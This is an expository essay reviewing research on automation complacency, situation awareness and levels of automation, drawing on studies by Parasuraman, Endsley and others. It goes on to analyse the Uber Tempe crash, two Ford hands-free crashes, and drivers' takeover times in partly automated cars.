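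The researchers had not expected the level of constant reliability to make no detectable difference. People whose program missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did no better or worse, statistically, than people whose program missed 2. It seems odd to call someone complacent about a program that misses almost half the malfunctions. The feedback may explain this. When participants pressed the right key, the pointer jumped back to the centre and held still, but a malfunction that nobody noticed went away after ten seconds. Someone who was not looking at the gauges could have seen a series of red lights and successful corrections, and concluded that the program was working well. The comparison is also weak, because there were only about six people at each level of constant reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt et al., 2019) cites a study in which people detected more failures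 when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people working manually.

Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation for the missed failures. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, worked with one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand for another ten. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sign that performance was worse after the automated period than before it. Ten minutes is too short to test for the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, but complacency appeared within about 20 minutes.

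### When monitoring was the only task

In the second experiment, people watched the gauges without also tracking a target or managing fuel. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability was constant or variable.

This result shows that people could see and recognise the failures. It also counts against the vigilance decrement as the main cause. If half an hour of watching gauges had reduced people's attention, those who did nothing else should have missed at least as many failures as those with other work to do. The difference was that the other tasks competed for attention. With three windows on the screen, participants had to look away from the target and the tanks to check the gauges, and those with constant automation seem to have stopped doing so.

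A heavy workload cannot fully explain the effect either, because the people with variable automation had the same three tasks and caught most of the failures. The effect seems to require both competing work and automation consistent enough for people to leave it alone. Complacency, at least in this experiment, therefore reflects where people direct their attention rather than general slackness, and a complacent supervisor may be working hard on something else.

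Two features of the single-task experiment limit this conclusion. Detection was so good that reliability could make little difference. Failures were also more frequent than in real systems. If the second experiment used the same schedule as the first, even the most reliable program missed one malfunction every five minutes on average, so the result is weak evidence about a supervisor who waits months for a failure. Such a supervisor might stop watching even with nothing else to do, because thoughts can compete for attention just as other tasks do. Gouraud and colleagues later found, in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), that this mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

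### Where people look, and what later experiments found

The 1993 paper inferred where people directed their attention from what they missed, while later researchers recorded eye movements. Gouraud and colleagues review several studies in which operators looked at the raw information, such as a gauge rather than its status light, less often when automation was on than when they worked manually. In other studies, people given an automated diagnosis called up fewer of the readings they could have checked it against. Gouraud and colleagues describe this as blind trust. The recordings support the weaker claim that people moved their attention elsewhere, which could also be a sensible choice when the automation is reliable and they have other work to do.

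The type of failure also matters. Automation can miss a problem, as it did in every failure in Parasuraman's experiment, or raise a false alarm when there is no problem. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. They overlooked misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms, and they detected failures less well under high workload. Inattention could explain the difference between misses and false alarms, because a false alarm draws the person's eyes to the display, where they can see that nothing is wrong, while a miss gives them no reason to look.

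Laboratory automation is usually much less reliable than the systems it stands in for. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (2026), an eye-tracking analysis, used data from 40 students who worked on a modern version of Parasuraman's task set with a warning system that was 70 per cent reliable. Foroughi and others came closer to real conditions in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023). For 40 minutes, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds that made just two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent caught the miss, while 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Everyone worked with the automation, so the experiment does not show how many people would have spotted the missed item unaided. But it is evidence that people miss failures even when failures are rare.

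The results of the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, described earlier, point to attention more than to trust. Among people whose automation resolved conflicts for them, those who felt more engaged in the task took over faster when the automation failed, and those who reported a higher workload were less accurate. Trust made no difference in that group. But Merritt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. None of these later experiments repeated the comparison between constant and variable reliability, and the evidence on it comes mainly from the 24 people tested in the early 1990s.

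Evidence from real operations is plentiful but harder to interpret. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's incident reports that found a probable vigilance failure in 77 per cent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. The two judgements are not independent, since an analyst who sees that a pilot failed to notice something has a reason to suspect over-reliance. Accident investigators face the same problem when they identify complacency in an individual, as they did with the test driver of a partly automated car.

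### Complacency and automation bias

A separate line of research studied people who use decision aids, which recommend or diagnose instead of running a process. It found two kinds of error, together called automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not prompt them, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because no warning came on. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the aid indicated a fire.

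In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias. They argued that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena and that attention is central to both. Psychologists had treated automation bias as a special kind of decision bias, a mental shortcut in which people give the machine's answer too much weight. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted this but added that people often also give too little attention to the information that would reveal the machine's mistake.

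The overlap is clearest in omission errors. A participant who missed a shifted pointer because the green light stayed on made an omission error, which the monitoring literature also counts as complacency. Attention explains commission errors less completely. Someone who follows wrong advice without consulting the instruments has failed to check, but someone who reads the instruments and still follows the advice has apparently discounted the reading. Attention can explain the second case only if the person looked at the instruments without taking in the reading, and researchers cannot establish that from eye tracking alone.

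Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Telling supervisors to pay attention is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Parasuraman's experimenters had given participants a similar instruction by telling them that the program would sometimes fail. Varying the program's reliability did help participants, but designers could not deliberately make a real autopilot less reliable to keep pilots alert.

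### Is it rational not to check?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experiments of this kind had not demonstrated complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some events. To call someone complacent, a researcher needs to know how often they should have checked and show that they checked less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* draws a three-part definition from the literature that includes this condition. A person must be monitoring an automated system, monitor it below an optimal or normative rate, and fail in performance as a result. Researchers often measure only the last part, by counting failures that people missed or were slow to detect.

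A simple calculation shows why a low rate of checking can be correct. Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given interval, an undetected failure costs 500 units, and a check costs 1 unit of time and effort. Suppose also that a check always finds the failure and prevents the loss. The expected loss from not checking is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost:

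0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units

On average, a check loses twice as much as it saves, so skipping it is rational. Someone who never checks will miss every failure, and an experimenter who counted only missed failures would call them complacent.

The answer changes when the loss from an undetected failure exceeds 1,000 units. If the failure causes a crash with a loss of 10 million units, the expected loss from not checking is 10,000 units, so skipping the check to save 1 unit would be reckless.

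High reliability makes each check less valuable. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail about once in 10 million hours of use. If a supervisor checks such a system once an hour, the check is worth making only if a crash would be more than about 10 million times as bad as the effort of one check. At two seconds of a pilot's time per check, 10 million checks take about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. An accident that kills hundreds of people is far worse than that, so the hourly check is still worth making. However, the downside of a check can be much greater than two seconds of effort if the pilot has to look away from something dangerous to make it.

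Parasuraman's experiment set no penalties for anything, and a missed malfunction had no consequences in the simulation. The experimenters had also asked participants to concentrate on the other tasks. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the malfunctions, because each lasted only ten seconds. That person would have had a low detection rate without any lapse of attention, and could reasonably have said that they were following instructions.

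The comparison between groups partly answers this argument. Everyone had the same instructions and tasks, and the people with variable automation caught far more failures without tracking or managing fuel any worse. More effective monitoring was therefore possible with little or no harm to the other tasks, although it may have taken more effort. Optimal sampling also does not easily explain the results of the people whose automation was constantly poor. They had 7 failures to catch in every block, compared with an average of 4.5 for the variable-reliability group, so a rational sampler should have checked at least as often. After the program stopped working altogether and people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves, the constant-reliability group still did worse. A defender of optimal sampling could reply that changing reliability is a good reason to keep checking, and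 that participants who never saw the program's misses could not have known how poor it was.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the matter by calculating the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks in a similar flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary, which counts against the view that they were sampling optimally. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should produce the opposite trend, because confidence in the automation grows the longer it runs without incident. Bagheri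 and Jamieson therefore concluded that the monitoring was poor but that complacency did not explain it. Their result would fit better with people slowly learning how best to divide their attention.

In the calculation the chance of failure is known, but real supervisors have to estimate it from experience, and a long run without failures is weaker evidence than it feels. After 1,000 uneventful intervals, a supervisor can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate the expected loss in the first example would be 1.5 units instead of 0.5, and skipping the check would be a mistake. With a crash at stake, the supervisor would need an uneventful record far longer than any one person's career before experience alone could justify skipping the check.

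## The 1995 navigation experiment on awareness and level of control

Parasuraman's experiment recorded which failures people missed but did not measure what they knew about the system at the time. Mica Endsley, who had proposed the three levels of situation awareness, and Esin Kiris measured such knowledge directly in a 1995 experiment on car navigation. They tested whether relying on an automated adviser lowers awareness, whether people then respond more slowly when the adviser fails, and whether leaving them part of the decision reduces these effects.

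### Five ways to share a decision

Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control. Students worked through navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision.

| Level of control | The expert system's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Makes a suggestion | Decides and acts |
| Consensual | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses |
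| Monitored | Decides, and acts unless the person objects | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | None |

The expert system then failed, and its users had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and measured awareness with questions, some about the facts of the problem and others about what those facts meant for the task.

People who had used the expert system took longer to decide than people who had worked manually throughout. The delay was longest after full automation and shorter after intermediate levels. Awareness followed the same pattern, but only at its second level, understanding. Users of the expert system knew the facts about as well as the manual group, but understood less well what those facts meant.

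Endsley and Kiris doubted that a vigilance decrement or complacency was the cause, because people who watched less should have got the facts wrong too. Poorer feedback was also unlikely, because everyone saw the same information. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone choosing a route must weigh distance against traffic, and so works out what each figure implies, whereas someone reading a recommendation can take in the same figures without relating them. Memory researchers have found a similar "generation effect", in which people remember material better if they produced it than if they only read it.

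This problem differs from the one in Parasuraman's experiment, where participants missed automation failures when they had other tasks but caught them when monitoring was their only task. Endsley and Kiris gave people only one task, and awareness still fell. If both results are right, a supervisor can look at the right display at the right time and still be out of the loop.

The argument for passive processing works by ruling out other explanations, so its strength depends on whether it has considered all the plausible ones. One alternative is that the full-automation group lacked practice. The manual group had spent the session making the kind of decision that Endsley and Kiris later timed, and the full-automation group had not. This difference could explain the slow decisions without any loss of awareness, although it explains the wrong answers about meaning less well. The experiment also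 found that low awareness and slow decisions went together across the levels of control, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

### Do intermediate levels keep people aware?

The result suggested that if people lose awareness because the machine makes their decisions, designers could limit the loss by leaving some of those decisions to the person. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, developed this idea into a scheme of ten levels. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the person, the computer or both. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out. In "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and implements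 the options, while both the person and the computer monitor the system.

Thirty students tried the levels in a computer game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the player had to eliminate them before they arrived. The game rewarded players for boxes they eliminated and penalised them for boxes they missed. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so players needed a strategy. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over control for a minute at three random moments. In the other two, the game froze three times while the player answered questions on all three levels of awareness, a method called SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique).

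Players dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation. They did worse when person and computer generated options together. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to overload, and the finding casts doubt on the hope that sharing a function keeps people usefully involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that implementation help, the most useful kind in normal play, did the most harm to players' recovery when the automation failed.

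Players were more aware when the computer selected the options, contrary to the 1995 experiment. They also reported less workload. The game may have overloaded them, so handing over some decisions left them more attention for following the boxes. If so, automation can help or harm awareness, depending on whether the person was already overloaded.

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, added a second task of watching a gauge. Another 30 people worked at five of the levels, with the automation on for anywhere from none to all of the session. The level affected awareness and performance on the main task much more than the time spent under automation did. That time mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge. Batch processing again gave the best overall performance, which favours leaving the planning to the person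 and the execution to the machine, at least while the machine is working.

### What the meta-analysis measured

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and then by result, giving tied ranks to conditions whose results did not differ significantly. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

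The 1995 experiment is a convenient example. Five levels of control make ten pairs. If manual control came out best, full automation worst, and the three intermediate levels tied, then more automation went with a worse result in seven pairs and the other three were ties. With the usual correction for ties, tau is

−7 ÷ √(10 × 7) = −0.84

which is the score the meta-analysis gives the experiment both for awareness and for manual performance after the failure. The averages over all the experiments were much weaker.

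| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistently a result moved in one direction, not how far. An average of −0.34 could come from delays of half a second or half a minute. The awareness result is also fragile. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain, and the average was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. Both gains came from experiments by Kaber and Endsley.

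The workload average fell short of the threshold the researchers had set, and one of its entries looks wrong. The meta-analysis gives the box game a score of +0.80, strong evidence that workload rose with automation, but the 1999 paper reports lower workload when the computer made the selections. Reversing the sign of that score would move the average from −0.24 to about −0.38.

Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which counts against any simple rule that medium automation is best. The drawbacks did seem to increase sharply once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to recommend or choose actions. This boundary fits the idea of passive processing well, because choosing an action forces a person to work out what the information means. Among the six experiments that crossed it, the average for manual performance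 after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured this, and both came from the group of Dietrich Manzey, one of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary is therefore a plausible hypothesis with very little evidence behind it so far.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students with at most a few hours of training. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four that recruited other people, such as air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel. Three of these measured awareness, and none found that it fell. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect. This is weak evidence either way, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, which the ranking method then counts as zero. However,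 all the awareness losses in the meta-analysis come from experiments with students.

Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a simulator of a whole control room, licensed nuclear operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. According to the trade-off model, operators with more automation should have been less aware and handled the failure worse. They handled it about equally well at every degree of automation, and their awareness scores rose with more automation. In an early summary of what appears to be the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning called the rise large, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30 per cent of the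 variation in scores that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers behind the trade-off model replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve that failed was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working. The equivalent in Endsley and Kiris's experiment would have been to close a road while leaving the expert system running. An assistant that still works should help people deal with a fault, and more assistance might help more. The objection is convincing, but while it means that the central prediction remains untested in control rooms, it doesn't show that the prediction holds there.

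Wickens and colleagues also disputed the awareness scores. To measure awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were in the current state of the plant. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and a well-trained operator could answer partly from general knowledge of the plant. With only eight crews per condition, the experiment might also have missed a moderate drop in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare the gains from automation with the losses.

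The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too easily. The ratings deserve some weight because they came from professionals who had just used the system. But people using a highly automated system may say they felt out of the loop simply because they had less to do, and these operators coped with the valve just as well.

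Jamieson and Skraaning also object that the levels do not describe real equipment. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later gave them up. A pilot can switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrust on and off separately, so the combinations do not form a single ranked scale. At an oil-drilling workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

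Kaber accepted that the experiments disagree with each other, but wanted finer-grained models and saw no reason to drop the levels without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the trade-off model could address some of the concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that after 65 years of unreliable predictions the concepts themselves are probably at fault, and that a theory can be wrong even if nobody has a better one. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes the problem without relying on levels. Her "automation conundrum" is that as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over. Bainbridge had made much the same point in 1983.

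### Is situation awareness an explanation?

In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised the concepts of situation awareness and complacency as "folk models", meaning everyday ideas presented as science. They gave three reasons. The first is that such terms replace one label with another. Suppose an investigator writes that the pilots of Flight 447 did not realise they had stalled because they had lost situation awareness. Losing situation awareness partly means not realising what is happening, so the sentence gives no cause. An explanation would break the failure down into smaller parts, such as what the displays showed, where the pilots looked and what they had learned to expect from a stall warning.

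Their second reason was that nobody can prove such an account wrong, because it relies on inferring a crew's awareness from how well the crew performed. The third was that people apply the terms far beyond the settings in which anyone has studied them.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance by comparing a person's answers with the true state of the system. For example, researchers can check whether a person is right that a fuel tank is filling, whatever happens next. They also argued that a supervisor with poor awareness of the system will still perform well for as long as the automation works. They added that the concept of awareness is useful for diagnosis, because a person who is overloaded needs a different remedy from a person who has misunderstood the system. They also cited experiments on complacency, like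 Parasuraman's, in which researchers created the conditions for it and predicted who would miss more failures.

The 1995 experiment supports this reply because its results could have contradicted Endsley and Kiris's explanation. They would have done so if awareness had been the same at every level of control, or if people had lost track of the facts as well as their meaning. Endsley and Kiris also separated awareness into parts, which Dekker and Hollnagel said the concept failed to do.

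But the later dispute over levels of automation gives the critics some support. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests of awareness with indirect signs of it, including failures to notice the automation's mistakes. Because their average counts these failures as low awareness, it cannot show that low awareness causes them. When awareness rose in the nuclear simulator, defenders of the model argued that the study had measured the wrong kind of awareness. They may well be right, since knowing which readings matter is different from knowing what the readings are. Still, a prediction is hard to refute if researchers decide what counts as awareness only after seeing the result. Agreeing on a test before the experiment would remove most of this difficulty.

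The critics are strongest on accident reports, because nobody questioned the pilots of Flight 447 about their awareness during the flight. A related objection is that awareness may not belong to one person. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, describe research that treats it as a property of people, instruments and procedures together. On Flight 447, the co-pilot who noticed the climb was not the one holding the stick. Testing either man alone would not have shown that the information was in the cockpit but did not change what the aircraft was doing.

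### Reading awareness from the body

The closest thing to a standard measure of awareness is freezing a simulator to ask questions, which can't be done in a real aircraft. Researchers have therefore looked for bodily signals that could replace the answers. The most thorough recent attempt is *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, by Smith, Endsley and Clark. In their study, 31 people aged 20 to 38 worked for 24 minutes on a NASA flight simulation similar to Parasuraman's, but with radio calls to answer and an autopilot that did the tracking until it disengaged.

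The simulation stopped 12 times, at intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. The screen went blank, and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. The questions covered, for example, whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank was filling or emptying (comprehension), and whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds (projection). Participants earned money for correct answers.

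Six sets of sensors recorded brain activity by EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain by infrared light, eye movements and pupil size, heartbeat, breathing, and sweating. The researchers then fitted models to predict each awareness score from the signals recorded during the same period, and tested the models on data not used to fit them.

Q² measures the model's accuracy by comparing the squared errors of its predictions with the errors from always guessing the average score. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model is no better than guessing the average. Q² was 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The EEG and the eye tracker contributed most to predicting projection and the total score, and a smaller set of sensors did about as well as all six.

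A Q² of 0.36 is a real but modest result: it means 36 per cent less squared error, which makes the typical error 20 per cent smaller. If people's scores typically differ from the average by 3 questions out of 18, a prediction from the sensors would still typically be wrong by 2.4. That might be accurate enough to compare two cockpit designs over many flights, but it is too rough for an autopilot to detect whether its pilot understands the situation at a given moment.

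Some of the prediction error comes from the questions, because people can guess the answers. Someone who guesses all six answers at one level has an 11 per cent chance of getting at least five right, so even a perfect sensor could not predict the scores exactly. Guessing may partly explain why the models predicted the total better than its parts. It cannot explain why they predicted comprehension so much less accurately than projection, since each level had six questions.

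The signals may also have reflected workload rather than awareness. To produce a wide range of scores, the researchers gave people 9 events in some stretches and 18 in others, and sometimes doubled the reward for correct answers. Heavier work changes the pupils, the heartbeat and the EEG, and it probably lowers awareness too. A model could therefore predict awareness fairly well by detecting workload, but it would fail with a supervisor whose awareness is low because they have too little to do.

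Reviews of the field find similar limits. Sekkati and colleagues describe a systematic review that began with 1,178 records and ended with 25 usable studies. Eye movements were the signal most reliably connected with direct tests of awareness. EEG looked promising, but the few studies of it used very different methods. Heart rate and sweating responded to workload and stress, but the evidence that they reflect awareness in particular was mixed. Samples were often small, sometimes fewer than 20 participants, and only a minority of studies checked the signals against an established test of awareness. Combining several kinds of signal usually worked better than using one.

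Comprehension was the level of awareness that fell in the 1995 experiment, and Smith, Endsley and Clark could not predict it at all. Eye movements can show that a person has looked at a fuel gauge, and EEG can give some indication of how much attention the person was paying, but neither has yet shown whether the person understands that the tank is emptying. A monitor built on today's signals would therefore be most likely to miss the kind of supervisor that Endsley and Kiris described, who has seen all the facts but not understood what they mean together.

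## Supervising a partly automated car

Endsley and Kiris's volunteers had the information in front of them but did not work out what it meant, whereas the test driver of an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, missed the information itself. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The car logged what its software detected and a camera filmed the driver, so investigators could compare the two second by second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

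### The Tempe crash

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which steered, braked, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights along mapped routes. The test driver had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when a pedestrian walked out from the central reservation, nowhere near a crosswalk.

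| Seconds before impact | The software | The test driver's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, classed as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, assumed to be standing still | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Down |
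| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually | On the road |
| 0.02 | Driver turns the wheel | On the road |

Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to step in during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision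 entirely. By then it could not, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software had therefore been tracking something in the road for more than four seconds before the driver got any alert. Even a conscientious driver would have had to spot the woman unaided. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have spotted her and would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen her, but the NTSB based its estimate on a much shorter distance.

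The test driver had spent almost 11 minutes, 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, along the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the speed limit there, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been dealing with the tablet that displayed information about the system, but according to its records, she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

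### Was it complacency?

The board named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Moray and Inagaki object that nobody can call a person complacent without knowing how often they should have looked. That objection is easy to answer here, because an attentive driver would have had about four seconds at most to respond, and a driver who looked away for longer could miss the whole emergency.

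Whether the automation caused the driver to look away is harder to establish. The investigators had no recordings of her driving an ordinary car, and some people watch their phones in those too. They relied on general research, including Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, in which the competing tasks were compulsory, whereas this driver chose her own distraction. The NTSB's explanation is plausible, because a person who has watched a car complete the same loop 73 times has good reason to expect it to do so again, but the evidence from the crash isn't enough to confirm it.

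Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond one driver. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 test drivers breaking its ban on phones. Managers probably missed others, because they seldom checked the in-car videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's videos.

The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against complacency contributed to the crash. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB criticised the change because it added to the driver's work and removed a safeguard. The extra work probably made no difference on this trip, since the driver was not using the tablet. The absence of a second person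 probably mattered more, because a colleague might have seen the pedestrian and would almost certainly have noticed the television show.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with Volvo's system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and monitored drivers' attention in real time.

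### Crashes with hands-free driver assistance

Uber's driver was a trained employee, but ordinary owners now supervise similar, if less ambitious, systems on motorways. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed, and on approved roads it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They must still watch the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

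In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

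The car's monitoring system also rated him attentive for all five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The system gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore avoid warnings while watching the road only 4 per cent of the time. This driver got two warnings, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each required at least five seconds of looking away, so his eyes were off the road for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds.

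The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two men who had stopped in the left lane. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the five seconds before impact. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road.

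The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and a car ahead of her that swerved away late may have hidden the stationary cars until the last few seconds. Her crash is therefore weak evidence of what automation does to a sober driver, though it is good evidence of a fault in the monitoring system. In the clearer San Antonio case, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation and thought he understood the system's limits. But above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving, and the owner's manual does not mention this, so even a driver who had read all of it could have expected the car to slow down.

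Neither crash shows whether people drive more safely with such systems than without them, because that comparison requires crash rates per mile in each mode. The official US record of crashes is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post the driver wrote on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash from the board's investigators a month later.

### How long it takes to take over

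To take back control, a driver must have their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but must also understand the situation and decide what to do. Researchers usually measure the physical part, as the time from the car's request to take over until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Many of the studies therefore tested people who knew roughly what to expect, which is seldom true of drivers on real roads.

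These times partly reflect how urgently the car warns the driver. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, cite a test-track study in which drivers took 2.3 seconds to respond to a single urgent alert but 17 seconds when the warnings built up in stages. The staged warnings indicated that they had time, and they seem to have used it. In another study that Schwarz and colleagues cite, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether the warning came five or seven seconds before an obstacle, but with five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

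A driver can grab the wheel by reflex before understanding why. The Tempe driver turned the wheel about one second after looking up, which would count as an excellent takeover time in most experiments.

Schwarz and colleagues tried to measure how long drivers take to regain normal control after physically taking over from an automated car. Twenty people used an automated car in a large moving simulator while answering trivia questions on a tablet. The car warned them 5, 10 or 30 seconds before they had to take over, for example because it was approaching a slow vehicle. The researchers separately timed how long drivers took to physically take over, return their gaze to the road and steady the car. Driving took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal after the physical takeover. A car at 70 mph travels about 0.3 to 0.5 miles in that time.

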